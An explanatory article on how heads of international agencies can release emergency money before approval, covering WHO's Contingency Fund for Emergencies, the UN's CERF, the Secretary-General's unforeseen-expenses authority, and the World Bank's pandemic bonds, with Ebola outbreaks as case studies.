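# Emergency funds that heads of international agencies can spend without prior approval

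## Why agencies keep money that can be spent before approval

International agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, belong to their member states, which control the money. An agency's governing body, an assembly, council or board of member states, approves a budget, and the head of the agency spends within it. Because nobody can budget for a particular epidemic or earthquake a year ahead, some agencies let their head, or an official acting for the head, spend money in a crisis first and answer to the members later. Often the money comes from a contingency fund, a reserve for such emergencies. Sometimes there is no reserve, only a standing permission to spend up to a limit, which the UN has had since its first budgets. Any new body that might have to act quickly, such as a jointly run artificial intelligence laboratory, would have to decide whether to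 copy these arrangements.

### The ordinary route to money

Article 17 of the UN Charter gives the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, the power to approve the budget and to divide the expenses among the members. The International Court of Justice (1962) read these powers together to mean that each member has a legal duty to pay its share once the Assembly has apportioned an expense. Under Article 56 of WHO's constitution (reproduced in the New Zealand archive Papers Past), the World Health Assembly similarly approves the budget and sets the scale for dividing expenses among members. Payments owed under such a scale are called assessed contributions.

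The UN General Assembly approves a budget once a year, late in the year. It adopted the 2026 budget on 30 December 2025, two days before the year began, according to the list of resolutions in the United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)*. Members can contest the details until the end. In that session, Russia and Cuba each proposed an oral amendment to an accompanying budget text, and the Assembly rejected both, according to the United Nations press service. A need that arises in February must wait for a later round of approval unless an exception covers it.

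An agency with an approved budget can also run short of cash because members pay late, pay only part of what they owe, or do not pay at all. The UN ended 2025 with a record $1.6 billion in unpaid contributions, Channel Africa reported. A financial rule made the shortage worse. The United Nations press service explained that the UN had to credit any unspent part of its budget back to members, even if the money was unspent only because members had not paid it. The General Assembly dropped that rule in mid-2026, according to UN News' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026).

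Many agencies rely mainly on voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and others. WHO was an extreme case at the time of the West African Ebola epidemic. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts appointed by WHO's Director-General to review the response, found that assessed contributions covered less than a quarter of the programme budget. Donors had earmarked most of the rest, restricting it to purposes they chose. WHO had no core funds for emergency response. A Director-General in that position may have a budget of billions and still be unable to pay for a team of epidemiologists next week, because the money is reserved for other programmes.

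The remaining option is to appeal for money. The agency publishes its needs and their cost, then waits for donors to decide, complete their paperwork and transfer the funds, by which time the crisis is already under way.

### Ebola in 2014

The Director-General's report to the Health Assembly of May 2015, WHO's *2014 Ebola virus disease outbreak and follow-up to the special session* (2015), is the clearest record of the delay this causes. When laboratories first confirmed Ebola in West Africa, WHO could draw only on its regular budget lines and modest bridge financing. It issued a first appeal on 27 March 2014 and a second on 10 April. Donors gave $7,006,230 in response, but WHO could not use the money until 5 June because of processing requirements, ten weeks after the first appeal and eight after the second. Donors had also tied most of it to narrow purposes, so WHO had trouble moving it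 to where it was needed as the epidemic changed.

WHO spent $15 million in the first three weeks of its response to the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. Its appeals for Ebola funding took six months to raise $26.9 million.

WHO was cautious about how much harm the delay did, writing only that early access to flexible money might have reduced the health consequences. That caution seems right, because the declaration of an emergency also came late. The Director-General did not declare a public health emergency of international concern, the highest alarm under the international health rules, until 8 August 2014, nine weeks after the donors' money had become usable. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel attributed this second delay to unreliable reporting from the affected countries, reluctance to challenge their governments, worry about trade, and memory of the criticism WHO had received for declaring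 an emergency over H1N1. Experienced staff had sent warnings, but these either did not reach senior leaders or did not persuade them.

A reserve could have paid for people and supplies in April and May, when some of WHO's own staff already saw the danger, but it could not have made the leadership recognize that danger. The panel still strongly supported a contingency fund as one of many reforms. By late May 2015 the epidemic had killed 11,132 people, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO shake-up approved after Ebola debacle* (2015).

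### WHO's earlier funds, and the CFE

WHO was meant to have such a reserve from the start. Article 58 of its constitution calls for a special fund "to meet emergencies and unforeseen contingencies". The Executive Board, a smaller body that acts for the Health Assembly, was to decide how to use it, not the Director-General. To allow a quick response to epidemics, another article in the text at Papers Past lets the Board authorise the Director-General to take the necessary steps.

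The Executive Board Special Fund, established under Article 58, dates from 1954, and WHO last used it in 1977. WHO set up another fund, the Public Health Emergency Fund, during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. It used this fund several times, including in the early response to Ebola, but the fund had no dependable source of new money. At the end of 2014 it held $86,000, enough to last about three hours at the 2009 rate of spending.

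Two smaller accounts worked better. The Rapid Response Account, for humanitarian emergencies, began in 2009 with $1.2 million from the United Kingdom. WHO had set up the other, an outbreak fund, in 2002 with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity. Both were revolving funds, which lent money and expected repayment from later donations. WHO considered both a success and credited their simple procedures. Yet one held about $1 million and the other less than $500,000. Together they would have covered roughly two days of spending at the H1N1 rate, so although they show that the mechanism can work, they are little evidence of whether it works at the scale of an epidemic.

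A larger fund had been proposed before 2015. In 2011, a committee that reviewed the H1N1 response recommended one of at least $100 million. The Health Assembly urged its members to support the committee's recommendations, but no separate fund was created, and emergency work was left to the ordinary programme budget. Three years later, that budget had little money for the Ebola response.

The WHO Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE) came out of this experience. According to PAHO's *World Health Assembly gives WHO green light* (2015), the Health Assembly approved the fund in May 2015, initially as a two-year pilot, with a target of $100 million to pay for up to three months of field operations. The fund pays for WHO's own response from the start of an emergency until money from appeals arrives. It does not pay for stockpiles or long research programmes. The Secretariat thought assessed contributions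 would suit the purpose, but consultations showed that members were unlikely to agree to increase them, so the fund depends on voluntary contributions.

The largest change from Article 58 concerns who decides. A draft decision of 18 May 2015, WHO's *2014 Ebola virus disease outbreak and follow-up to the Special Session* (2015), put the fund under the Director-General's authority, "with disbursement at his or her discretion". Members proposed many amendments, which the draft prints in brackets. Egypt wanted a revolving fund. Panama, Argentina and Mexico wanted procedures for transparency and the submission of accounts. The only amendment proposed to the sentence on discretion, from the United Kingdom, widened the power by letting the Director-General delegate it. At that stage, at least, members were bargaining over purpose and accounting, and hardly at all over whether one official should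 be able to spend before approval.

### CERF, from loans to grants

The UN had set up a humanitarian fund of this kind more than twenty years earlier. After a General Assembly resolution of 19 December 1991, the Secretary-General created the Central Emergency Revolving Fund, with a target of $50 million from voluntary contributions. The founding rules, the United Nations' *Establishment and operation of the Central Emergency Revolving Fund* (1992), delegated spending authority to the Emergency Relief Coordinator, the under-secretary-general who acts for the Secretary-General in these matters. The fund could only lend, so a UN agency took an advance to begin work and repaid it from the first donations to its appeal.

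A loan of this sort helps when donors are slow, but much less when they are not going to pay, because the agency then owes money it does not have. In December 2005, a year after the Indian Ocean tsunami, the General Assembly added grants, which agencies need not repay, and the fund became the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). The UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work, gave two reasons for the change in *United Nations Launches Central Emergency Response Fund* (2006). The lag between a disaster and the arrival of money "can be deadly", and some crises attract little attention from the press or donors, however urgent they are. The enlarged fund had a target of $500 million, and more than 30 governments had pledged over $200 million by the time it opened on 9 March 2006.

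The CFE finances WHO's own emergency work, while CERF gives money to agencies across the UN system, including WHO.

### Cash, permission and room within the budget

Both funds hold cash, but the UN Secretary-General's yearly authority for unforeseen expenses does not. People often confuse the two kinds of arrangement. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), the expert committee that examines UN spending for the General Assembly, distinguished the authority to spend from the provision of money in its report *Unforeseen and extraordinary expenses* (United Nations, 1968). It also described a third device, moving money within an existing budget.

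| Device | What the head of the agency has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency fund | Cash in an account | CFE, CERF |
| Commitment authority | Permission to take on expenses up to a limit, with or without cash behind it | The Secretary-General's authority for unforeseen expenses |
| Transfer within the budget | Freedom to use savings from one approved item for another | Moves between items in one section of the UN budget |

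Transfers within the budget draw the least notice but may pay for the most unforeseen spending. Under the rules of 1968, the Secretary-General could not move money from one section of the budget to another without authorisation. He considered himself free to move it within a section, provided that the expense served a programme the Assembly had approved. United Nations records showed that transfers of this kind had paid for most unforeseen spending in earlier years. The method depends on some other activity costing less than planned. It also helps little where most of the budget is earmarked, as it was at WHO.

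Commitment authority has the opposite weakness. It lets an agency sign contracts and hire people at once, but it doesn't provide the cash to pay them. During the Ebola epidemic in 2014, the General Assembly approved commitment authority for a special UN mission against the disease. The United Nations yearbook notes that the mission would draw on regular budget cash, putting more pressure on an already strained account. Budget papers list commitment authority separately from appropriations. For 2026, the United Nations Secretariat asked the Assembly to appropriate about $2.96 billion for the programme budget and to grant commitment authority of up to $181.8 million for one-time costs.

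The terminology is confusing because the UN's regular budget has also had a "contingency fund" since the late 1980s, and that fund has little to do with emergencies. The United Nations describes it as a provision for part of the extra expenditure that comes up during a budget period, and its purpose is to keep budgeting orderly.

The Secretary-General's authority, the oldest of the three main arrangements, dates from the UN General Assembly's *Budget of the United Nations for the Financial Years 1946 and 1947* (1947), a resolution of 14 December 1946. Footnotes to that resolution called an expense "unforeseen" if it arose from an approved programme but nobody had expected it, and "extraordinary" if it lay outside the programme. The distinction was hard to apply, and from 1948 the Assembly mostly treated the two together. It has renewed the authority ever since, usually without dispute. The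 International Court of Justice found that members voted against it in only three years between 1947 and 1959, each time because of an item about decorations for the Korean War.

The modern text, the UN General Assembly's *Unforeseen and extraordinary expenses for 2025* (2024), authorises the Secretary-General to "enter into commitments" but does not supply the money. The cash comes from the Working Capital Fund, which holds money that member states have advanced to the UN. The UN General Assembly's *Working Capital Fund for 2020* (2019) allows the Secretary-General to draw on the fund for this purpose, and the Russian text of the resolution for 2026, the UN General Assembly's *Фонд оборотных средств на 2026 год* (2025), has the same clause. He must then submit supplementary estimates to the Assembly, so members approve the expense after he has incurred it.

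### What "without prior approval" means

Member states have consented to all of these arrangements in general terms, by creating the fund or renewing the authority. Prior approval here means that the governing body or its committee consents to a particular expense before the agency makes it. The Secretary-General needs such approval, in the form of ACABQ's concurrence, for most unforeseen expenses. The main exception, in the 2025 text, covers up to $8 million a year in commitments that he certifies as relating to peace and security.

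Spending from these funds also still needs sign-off inside the agency. The CFE remains subject to WHO's financial regulations. Under the later CERF rules, set out in the United Nations' *Establishment and operation of the Central Emergency Response Fund* (2010), the Emergency Relief Coordinator may in exceptional cases commit grant money before an agency has asked for it. But the money is paid out only after the Coordinator and the agency have exchanged formal letters and the UN's Controller, its chief finance official, has received a payment request.

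## Who can release the money, and how fast it moves

WHO aims to release money from the CFE within 24 hours of a request. The Emergency Relief Coordinator can approve a CERF grant in as little as 48 hours, according to the Food Security Cluster, a group that coordinates food aid agencies in emergencies. Both figures cover only the time between a request and a decision. An epidemic may spread for weeks before anyone requests money, and the money may take weeks more to reach responders after the decision.

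### How WHO staff ask for CFE money

Only WHO offices can apply to the CFE, but WHO may use the money to buy supplies, hire outside bodies or support a government directly. Under WHO's staff manual, the request typically comes from the incident manager, the official who runs the response to a particular event. The incident manager emails a completed standard form to the fund's manager at headquarters.

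The form must be accompanied by a plan of action with a budget and the support the response needs from the country office, the regional office and headquarters. The incident manager also has to send an appeal to donors, with a strategy for raising money. WHO wants the appeal at the outset because the CFE covers only the gap before donors pay. For sums above $50,000, WHO expects the incident manager to repay the fund from later donations.

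The amount the incident manager may request depends on whether WHO has graded the event, meaning formally assigned it a severity level. The maximum for an ungraded event is $50,000, which is enough to send investigators. On 2 May 2026, for example, the United Kingdom notified WHO of an unexplained respiratory illness aboard a cruise ship, the MV Hondius. WHO released $50,000 the same day to investigate an undiagnosed respiratory illness in Cape Verde, according to *Allocations*, its list of CFE releases. The illness on the ship turned out to be a hantavirus infection.

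There is no upper limit for a graded event, but the amount determines who must approve it. For requests up to $500,000, the fund manager needs the consent of the assistant director-general for emergency response or their delegate. The 24-hour target applies to these requests. Larger requests go to the executive director of WHO's Health Emergencies Programme and can take longer. The executive director must also approve any request from a director at headquarters.

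After approval, the fund manager and the finance department open a separate account for the event, and this account pays for work in the responding office's plan. Because this bookkeeping could delay a response, under the manual the fund manager can charge the first expenses to a general plan at headquarters and move them to the event's account later.

The money is for the first three months of WHO's response, which WHO can extend to six months if the need persists and no other funding is available. The three-month period can also restart if the emergency escalates significantly. A WHO office must first report that the situation has worsened, a new risk assessment or grading must confirm it, and the assistant director-general must agree. The executive director then decides. A long war with repeated outbreaks could therefore qualify several times, but the fund cannot pay the standing costs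 of the emergencies programme.

Smaller requests may never reach WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE). Five of WHO's six regions have their own emergency funds, which usually pay for checking and assessing an event and for the first response. The CFE takes over when a request exceeds a regional fund's limit or 75% of the money left in it.

### Who decides at WHO

The 2015 draft decision left CFE spending to the Director-General's discretion, but WHO has since delegated it. Under the procedure in the manual, either the assistant director-general or the executive director gives each approval, and the Director-General has no role.

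Yet the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has described releases as his own. "Today, I have released US$ 500 000", he told reporters on 15 May 2026 (WHO, 2026). Five days later he said he had approved another $3.4 million, according to a second transcript (WHO, 2026). Under the manual, neither release needed his approval, because the assistant director-general could approve up to $500,000 and the executive director could approve the $3.4 million.

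The statements and the manual are compatible, since a head who delegates a power normally keeps it. Two officials below the Director-General can probably release CFE money without him, and he may still make the decision himself, or announce it in his own name, when an outbreak is prominent enough. Tedros did not have to sign the releases of May 2026 personally. That matters more than whether he did, because a 24-hour target would be much harder to meet if every request had to wait for one person.

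### What WHO releases in practice

The first release of money was exactly $500,000 for several outbreaks, including Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and in Uganda in 2022, and Marburg virus disease in Equatorial Guinea in February 2023, according to WHO's list of news about the fund. This is the limit of the fast procedure. The limit probably often determines the size of the first payment more than any estimate of need does, and WHO probably asks for more once it knows how bad the situation is.

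Larger sums can move just as quickly, though. WHO released $3 million for Marburg virus disease in Tanzania on 20 January 2025, the day the country confirmed its outbreak. It released $5 million for Myanmar on 29 March 2025, the day after a major earthquake there.

The Myanmar release was the largest of 2025. WHO spent $29.6 million from the fund on 24 emergencies that year, and half of them received less than $500,000 each. WHO has made larger releases in other years, such as $16 million for a health crisis in the Horn of Africa in 2022. Since the rules set no maximum for a graded event, the practical limit is the amount in the account.

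### How a CERF request works

CERF has a longer procedure because it serves many agencies. UN agencies and the International Organization for Migration (IOM) can receive its grants. Charities and other non-governmental organisations can receive the money only through one of these agencies.

The request normally comes from the UN's resident coordinator, the senior UN official in a country, or from a humanitarian coordinator where the UN has appointed one. In its handbook, CERF (2025) tells coordinators to contact the fund's secretariat immediately after the event. For a sudden disaster, they have at most a week to send a short statement of what the money would be for. They consult the UN agencies in the country but set the priorities themselves, and CERF warns them against lengthy consultations.

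The secretariat then makes a recommendation, and the Emergency Relief Coordinator decides whether to pay and how much. If the decision is positive, the agencies have about a week to write full project proposals. The secretariat checks these, and the Emergency Relief Coordinator gives final approval before CERF pays. A country team that used all the time allowed at both stages would spend two weeks on its submissions alone.

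The UN has several ways to shorten this delay. Agencies can date the start of a project up to six weeks early, though not before the emergency began, according to *CERF Prioritisation and Decision Making* (2025) by OCHA, the UN humanitarian office that houses the CERF secretariat. An agency that is sure of its grant can begin work with its own reserves and charge the cost to CERF afterwards. The share of rapid response projects using this option rose from 31% in 2019 to 50% in 2023.

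The Emergency Relief Coordinator can act before any request arrives. This power was once reserved for exceptional cases, but using it is now one of OCHA's standard methods for particularly urgent situations. The country team skips the opening statement and goes straight to writing projects. In August 2026, for example, the Coordinator fast-tracked money to prepare the Central African Republic for Ebola after cases appeared in neighbouring provinces of Congo, according to OCHA's *United Nations (UN) relief chief fast-tracks funds for Ebola readiness*.

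### What the Emergency Relief Coordinator weighs

The main test for CERF funding is whether the crisis calls for a significant expansion of humanitarian work; there is no equivalent of WHO's grades. The secretariat looks at how many more people need life-saving help, how severe their needs are, what help would cost, what capacity the country already has and whether CERF money would make a difference.

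These facts are hard to establish in the first days of a disaster, so the secretariat relies partly on automated estimates. The US Geological Survey, for example, publishes a forecast of deaths and economic damage within minutes of an earthquake. OCHA accepts that it must decide on the best information available, even if it later proves wrong. If the scale is unclear, the Coordinator can release an amount typical for that kind of disaster and add to it later.

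To suggest an amount, staff compare the request with earlier grants. They use a statistical model, based on data since 2014, with four inputs:

- the type of emergency
- the total cost of the response
- the number of people the agencies plan to help
- an index of the country's risk and vulnerability

After the model produces a range, staff consider other funding, whether the agencies can finish the work in time and, especially for large grants, how much cash CERF has. The UK Government Actuary's Department reviewed the model and judged it fit for purpose. The Coordinator can depart from the model if the circumstances of a crisis justify doing so.

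This is more analysis than the CFE manual requires, partly because the funds serve different purposes. WHO has to decide whether to start its own response, while the Emergency Relief Coordinator has to choose among crises, sectors and agencies that compete for the same money.

### Which CERF rules have changed since 2010

Several figures in the 2010 bulletin, which the UN replaced in 2020, are out of date. The fund's annual target has risen from $500 million to $1 billion, and the loan facility has shrunk from $50 million to $30 million.

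The split between CERF's rapid response grants and its grants for underfunded emergencies has hardly changed since 2010. At that time, at least two thirds of grant money had to go to rapid response, and the handbook now puts the share at approximately two thirds. The remaining third or so goes to long-running crises that donors have neglected, rather than to sudden events. The Coordinator typically chooses which countries receive this money twice a year.

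The 2010 bulletin also set a normal maximum of $30 million for the rapid response to any one crisis. That figure is a poor guide to what the Coordinator can allocate today. OCHA's seven factors for setting an amount do not include a fixed maximum, and on 22 May 2026 the current Coordinator, Tom Fletcher, allocated "up to $60 million" for Ebola in Congo and the wider region (Fletcher, 2026, *Statement on the Ebola outbreak*). This was twice the 2010 figure, but it covered several countries, and the word "normally" in the bulletin had always allowed exceptions.

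Under the United Nations' 2010 rules, an agency seeking a loan ordinarily had to agree on the loan's purpose, budget and repayment terms in an exchange of letters and supply copies of donors' pledges. In a particularly urgent emergency, the Coordinator could advance the money first, but the agency then had to complete the letters within 30 days or repay the whole loan immediately. The 2025 handbook still calls for a letter, a formal agreement, a budget and evidence of pledges, though the Coordinator can waive the evidence of pledges.

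### How similar funds compare

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) runs a comparable fund for its national societies, the Disaster Response Emergency Fund (DREF). It approves requests within 24 hours and pays in less than 72 hours, according to DevelopmentAid's *IFRC-DREF allocates 77.4 million Swiss francs globally in 2025*. The fund supported 170 operations in 2025, with an average of about 455,000 Swiss francs each.

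The Pandemic Fund, which makes grants to help countries prepare for pandemics, could not support the Ebola response in 2026 until its governing board approved the use of emergency procedures. The board held an extraordinary meeting and made up to $220.6 million available, as allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026) reported on 2 June.

| Fund | Who decides | Limit | Time |
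|---|---|---|---|
| CFE, ungraded event | Assistant director-general or delegate | $50,000 | Target of 24 hours |
| CFE, graded event | Assistant director-general or delegate | $500,000 | Target of 24 hours |
| CFE, larger sums for graded events | Executive director | None in the rules | Can exceed 24 hours |
| CERF rapid response | Emergency Relief Coordinator | Normally $30 million per crisis under the 2010 rules | First approval in as little as 48 hours |
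| DREF | IFRC | Meant for small and medium emergencies | Approval within 24 hours, payment in under 72 |
| Pandemic Fund, emergency procedures | Governing board | $220.6 million for Ebola in 2026 | Within 16 days of WHO's emergency declaration |

Waiting for board approval therefore delayed the Pandemic Fund by about two weeks in this case. That is slow compared with the CFE but much faster than a UN agency's ordinary budget, and the board was deciding on more than fifty times as much money as WHO had released by 20 May. A board that can meet at short notice may be a reasonable alternative to an official acting alone when the sum is very large and a smaller fund can cover the first two weeks.

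According to CERF (2026), the fund released money for Bangladesh 16 minutes after a flood warning in 2025. The UN had agreed on a plan and a trigger in advance, so nobody had to assess the disaster on the day.

### Two Ebola outbreaks

WHO released $500,000 for an Ebola outbreak in Kasai Province, Congo, on 3 September 2025, the day before the government declared the outbreak. It released another $1.5 million on 8 September. The government declared the outbreak over on 1 December. Health authorities usually make that declaration after 42 days without a new case, so the last patient had probably recovered by about 20 October, six weeks after the second release.

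In 2026 WHO released money about as quickly, but the outbreak went very differently. On 5 May it received a report of suspected cases in Ituri Province, in north-eastern Congo, and sent a team to investigate. The first samples tested negative for Ebola. A laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed the disease on 14 May, and WHO released $500,000 the next day. By then experts believed the virus had circulated undetected for around two months, according to Reuters' *UN sends emergency funds and staff to tackle Congo Ebola crisis* (2026).

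Tedros declared a public health emergency of international concern on 17 May, the first time a Director-General had done so without first convening the committee that advises on such declarations. WHO released another $3.4 million on 19 May, for both Congo and Uganda. By the next day there were 51 confirmed cases in Congo and almost 600 suspected cases across the epidemic. WHO had money one day after confirmation in 2026 and declared an emergency two days after that, whereas in 2014 it waited ten weeks for its first usable donations and took even longer to declare an emergency.

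The epidemic still grew faster than the funding. Congo had 515 confirmed cases by 6 June, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). This was a tenfold rise since 20 May, though some of it probably came from testing people who were already suspected cases. On 5 June, WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, had asked donors for $518 million. By mid-June, donors had paid less than 10% of their pledges to the response, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026).

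CERF money also came more gradually than the announcement of up to $60 million suggested. On 18 June Fletcher allocated $4 million of it to Uganda, according to Xinhua's *UN allocates 4 mln USD to support Uganda's Ebola response* (2026). Another $8 million followed a week later to help Burundi and South Sudan prepare, UN News' *World News in Brief* (2026) reported. By mid-August, twelve weeks after the announcement, the total for Congo and its neighbours was $24 million. Fletcher then added $30.5 million and warned that "Ebola is winning", according to allAfrica's *'Ebola Is Winning'* (2026). An announced figure may be the upper limit of planned spending, and agencies cannot use the money to hire anyone until the Coordinator has divided it into grants.

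By late August the response plan for Congo had grown to $2.1 billion, and donors had funded 48% of it, according to Arab News' *UN chief appeals for $1.1 bn in Ebola aid for DR Congo* (2026). The $3.9 million that WHO released in May was less than 0.2% of the plan's total. By 2 December Congo had recorded 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the virus was still spreading in 44 health zones.

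### Why quick money does not explain the outcomes

Agencies release more money when an outbreak looks more dangerous, so the size of a release partly reflects how bad things already are. The 2025 outbreak therefore doesn't prove that early money works. WHO released about twice as much in the first week of the larger 2026 epidemic, and judging the money by the outcome there would suggest that early money fails, or even that more of it makes things worse. WHO has an interest in presenting 2025 as proof, since it uses reports from CFE-funded responses to attract further donations.

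The two outbreaks also differed in ways unrelated to the fund. There is a licensed vaccine against the virus that caused the 2025 outbreak, but the 2026 epidemic came from Bundibugyo virus, a related species that had no approved vaccine or treatment. The epidemic started in a mining area where people move around a lot and fighting had recently displaced more than 100,000 people. In November WHO called rising insecurity, which money cannot quickly fix, the greatest obstacle to expanding the response.

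Uganda makes a better comparison, because it faced the same virus at the same time and received money from the same CFE release. It had recorded 20 cases by mid-August. A WHO committee commended its government for controlling the disease rapidly, with no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). In Congo, the epidemic was still growing quickly. How soon WHO released the money does not explain this difference. Uganda had fewer infections to trace, and its early cases were linked to transmission in Congo, so health workers had a better idea of where to look.

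In Congo, the first release of money was available almost from the start, before there were enough trained staff, vehicles, beds and safe roads for the response. Health workers were following up 9% of contacts in the first week and 84% by 18 August, according to UN News' *100 days of Ebola and the race to stop the spread* (2026). Over the same period, the number of treatment beds rose from fewer than 10 to more than 1,300.

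The CFE is still useful, because without it WHO might have had to wait for donors who had paid less than a tenth of their pledges a month later. The two cases support the narrower claim that WHO can decide to release money within about a day of confirming an outbreak. They are a slightly uncertain test of the 24-hour target, because WHO publishes the date of each release but not of each request. In 2026, the time between request and release was a small part of the delay. The virus had spread for two months before anyone identified it, and the first negative tests added several more days, while a WHO team was already in the area.

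To find out whether early money saves lives, researchers would need to compare similar outbreaks that received money at different speeds. This is difficult now that WHO releases some money within days for nearly every serious outbreak. Researchers can more easily measure whether the money reaches the people who need to spend it.

### How long CERF money takes to reach those who do the work

WHO runs the operations that the CFE pays for. With CERF, an agency such as UNICEF often passes part of its grant to a charity or other partner that does the work. CERF has studied how long it takes to pass the money on, using reports from its country coordinators.

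In 2011, agencies took an average of 54.5 working days to pay their partners after CERF paid them, according to CERF. For rapid response grants the average was 44 working days, or almost nine weeks, down from 54 the year before. The overall average fell again in 2012, but only to 52.1 working days (CERF 2014). The 2010 analysis covered just 108 payments, compared with 801 for 2012, so the apparent improvement since 2010 is less certain than the finding that money takes weeks to reach partners.

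CERF's Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts, praised the secretariat for paying agencies faster but expressed "serious concern" about how slowly agencies then paid their partners, according to CERF (2012). Most of the delay occurred outside the part of the process that the secretariat controlled, and a target for approvals within 48 hours did not measure it.

These averages probably overstate the delay to the work itself. A partner may begin with its own money or with supplies from the agency, and some agencies do much of the work themselves. CERF reported that in 2020 agencies began work an average of 3.5 days after applying. After the explosion in the port of Beirut that year, WHO and the World Food Programme started their response on the same day, knowing that CERF money was coming. But the 3.5-day average is counted from the application, which can come two weeks after a disaster,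 and measures when agencies begin work, not when their partners receive money.

The figures for partners are also more than ten years old, and agencies have since tried to shorten the wait. UNICEF (2016) encouraged its country offices to sign agreements with partners before an emergency so they would not have to negotiate terms during one. Its offices were receiving their budgets within two days of CERF's approval letter. WHO's *Managing OCHA's CERF CBPFs and DG ECHO Grants* allows two days for WHO to countersign such a letter. These steps deal with the paperwork around a grant, which seemed to take much of the time.

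The early start date helps most when an agency has its own cash. A large agency can spend from its reserves on the first day and recover the cost when CERF pays, but a small local charity often cannot. WHO's reserve for this purpose is the CFE. Under its manual, staff can backdate a CERF project by up to six weeks, so that CERF can cover costs the CFE paid at the onset of an emergency.

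## Releasing money by a preset trigger instead of a judgement

CERF released money for Bangladesh within 16 minutes in 2025 because the UN had already decided which flood warning would release it. The warning was a preset trigger, a measurable condition agreed in advance that releases money without a fresh judgement. The condition might be a river level, the magnitude of an earthquake or a number of deaths. Insurers use such triggers because they are fast. According to Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, payment usually takes days or weeks, compared with months or even years when someone must first prove and assess the loss.

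A preset trigger can release money for an event that turns out to do little harm, or fail to release it in a disaster that does not meet the trigger's terms. Insurers call the chance of either mistake basis risk. Officials who decide case by case make both mistakes too, but they can revise their decisions soon afterwards.

### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

In 2016, the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) for the world's poorest countries, in response to the same slow fundraising for Ebola that led WHO to create the CFE. The facility had a cash window, from which a steering body could spend donors' money at its discretion, and an insurance window, which opened in July 2017 and paid only when an outbreak met preset conditions.

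The insurance offered up to $425 million, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). Bonds supplied $320 million of this, and swaps, which were contracts with insurance companies, supplied the rest. Bond investors lent the Bank money for three years and earned a premium of 11.5% or 6.9%, depending on the risk, as Bloomberg Markets' *Do Pandemic Bonds Work?* reported. They got their money back unless a qualifying outbreak occurred, in which case some or all of it went to the affected countries.

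Reuters' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks* (2017) reports that Michael Bennett, the Bank's head of derivatives, said the facility could have mobilised about $100 million by July 2014 had it existed then, three months before money on that scale began to flow. WHO's Director-General had not yet declared an emergency in July. But the Bank had designed the facility with the 2014 Ebola epidemic in mind, so that epidemic was an easy test. Madhav and colleagues warn designers against building a trigger around the latest disaster, since the next one may look different.

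For a coronavirus, the insurance paid only if an outbreak met all of these conditions:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since it began.
- The running total of cases had reached 250.
- At least 250 people had died in countries served by the Bank's two main lending arms.
- More than one country had 20 or more deaths.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of cases.
- Cases were growing exponentially, according to calculations by an outside firm, AIR Worldwide.

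### Why the insurance did not pay for Ebola in Congo

By late August 2019, an Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo had caused almost 1,700 confirmed deaths, far more than the insurance required, according to Artemis, a trade publication on catastrophe bonds. But a payout also required 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people had died in neighbouring Uganda. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation in Washington, pointed out that some deaths there may have gone unrecorded.

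Bennett told Karin Strohecker of Reuters that the Bank had designed the bonds to cover cross-border events. Madhav and colleagues largely accept this defence. In their view, the trigger worked as intended, and critics should have objected to the decision to insure only epidemics in several countries. The distinction is fair, but it was of little use to Congo, because a virus is easiest to contain before it crosses a border, when this insurance could not pay.

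The trigger had excluded this outbreak, but a committee using its judgement released money for it from the cash window. WHO and UNICEF received $50 million in 2019. The window had already provided $11.4 million for another Ebola outbreak in Congo in 2018.

### COVID-19 and the end of the facility

China informed WHO of the new virus on 31 December 2019, so the 12-week wait ruled out any payment before late March. The outbreak first met the growth condition in the two weeks from 31 March to 13 April, and AIR Worldwide confirmed this on 16 April, more than 15 weeks after China's report. The insurers' money reached the facility on 24 April and the bondholders' money on 15 May, according to the World Bank. The steering body divided the total among 64 countries on 27 April, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. All transfers were complete by 30 September.

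The payout was $195.84 million, less than half of the cover, although the Bank had bought the insurance for this kind of event. The payout was limited because the Bank had divided the insurance into two classes of bonds and swaps. The riskier class, worth $150 million, covered coronaviruses in full. The other, worth $275 million, was mainly for influenza and paid only 16.67% of its value for a coronavirus. The total was therefore the most the insurance could pay for a coronavirus, regardless of the number of deaths.

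Waiting was also expensive. The Center for Global Development cited WHO estimates that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million one month after that. If a new epidemic grew in the same way, a 14-week wait would use up most of the time in which a few million dollars could make a large difference.

Olga Jonas, an economist who had coordinated the Bank's work on pandemic influenza, argued in *Nature* that the Bank had made payouts less likely in order to sell the bonds to investors, according to GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*. Madhav and colleagues suspect a similar motive for the growth condition, the hardest one for outsiders to check. It may have reassured investors that an outbreak would still be getting worse when the money arrived.

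The Center for Global Development objected instead that the Bank did not need insurance, however well designed the trigger. The Bank was paying about $36 million a year to avoid a possible loss of about $430 million. It could easily have borne that loss itself, because its yearly disbursements had risen or fallen by more than that amount in eight of the previous nine years. At that price, the insurance was worth buying on average only if investors could expect to lose the equivalent of the full $430 million about once every 12 years.

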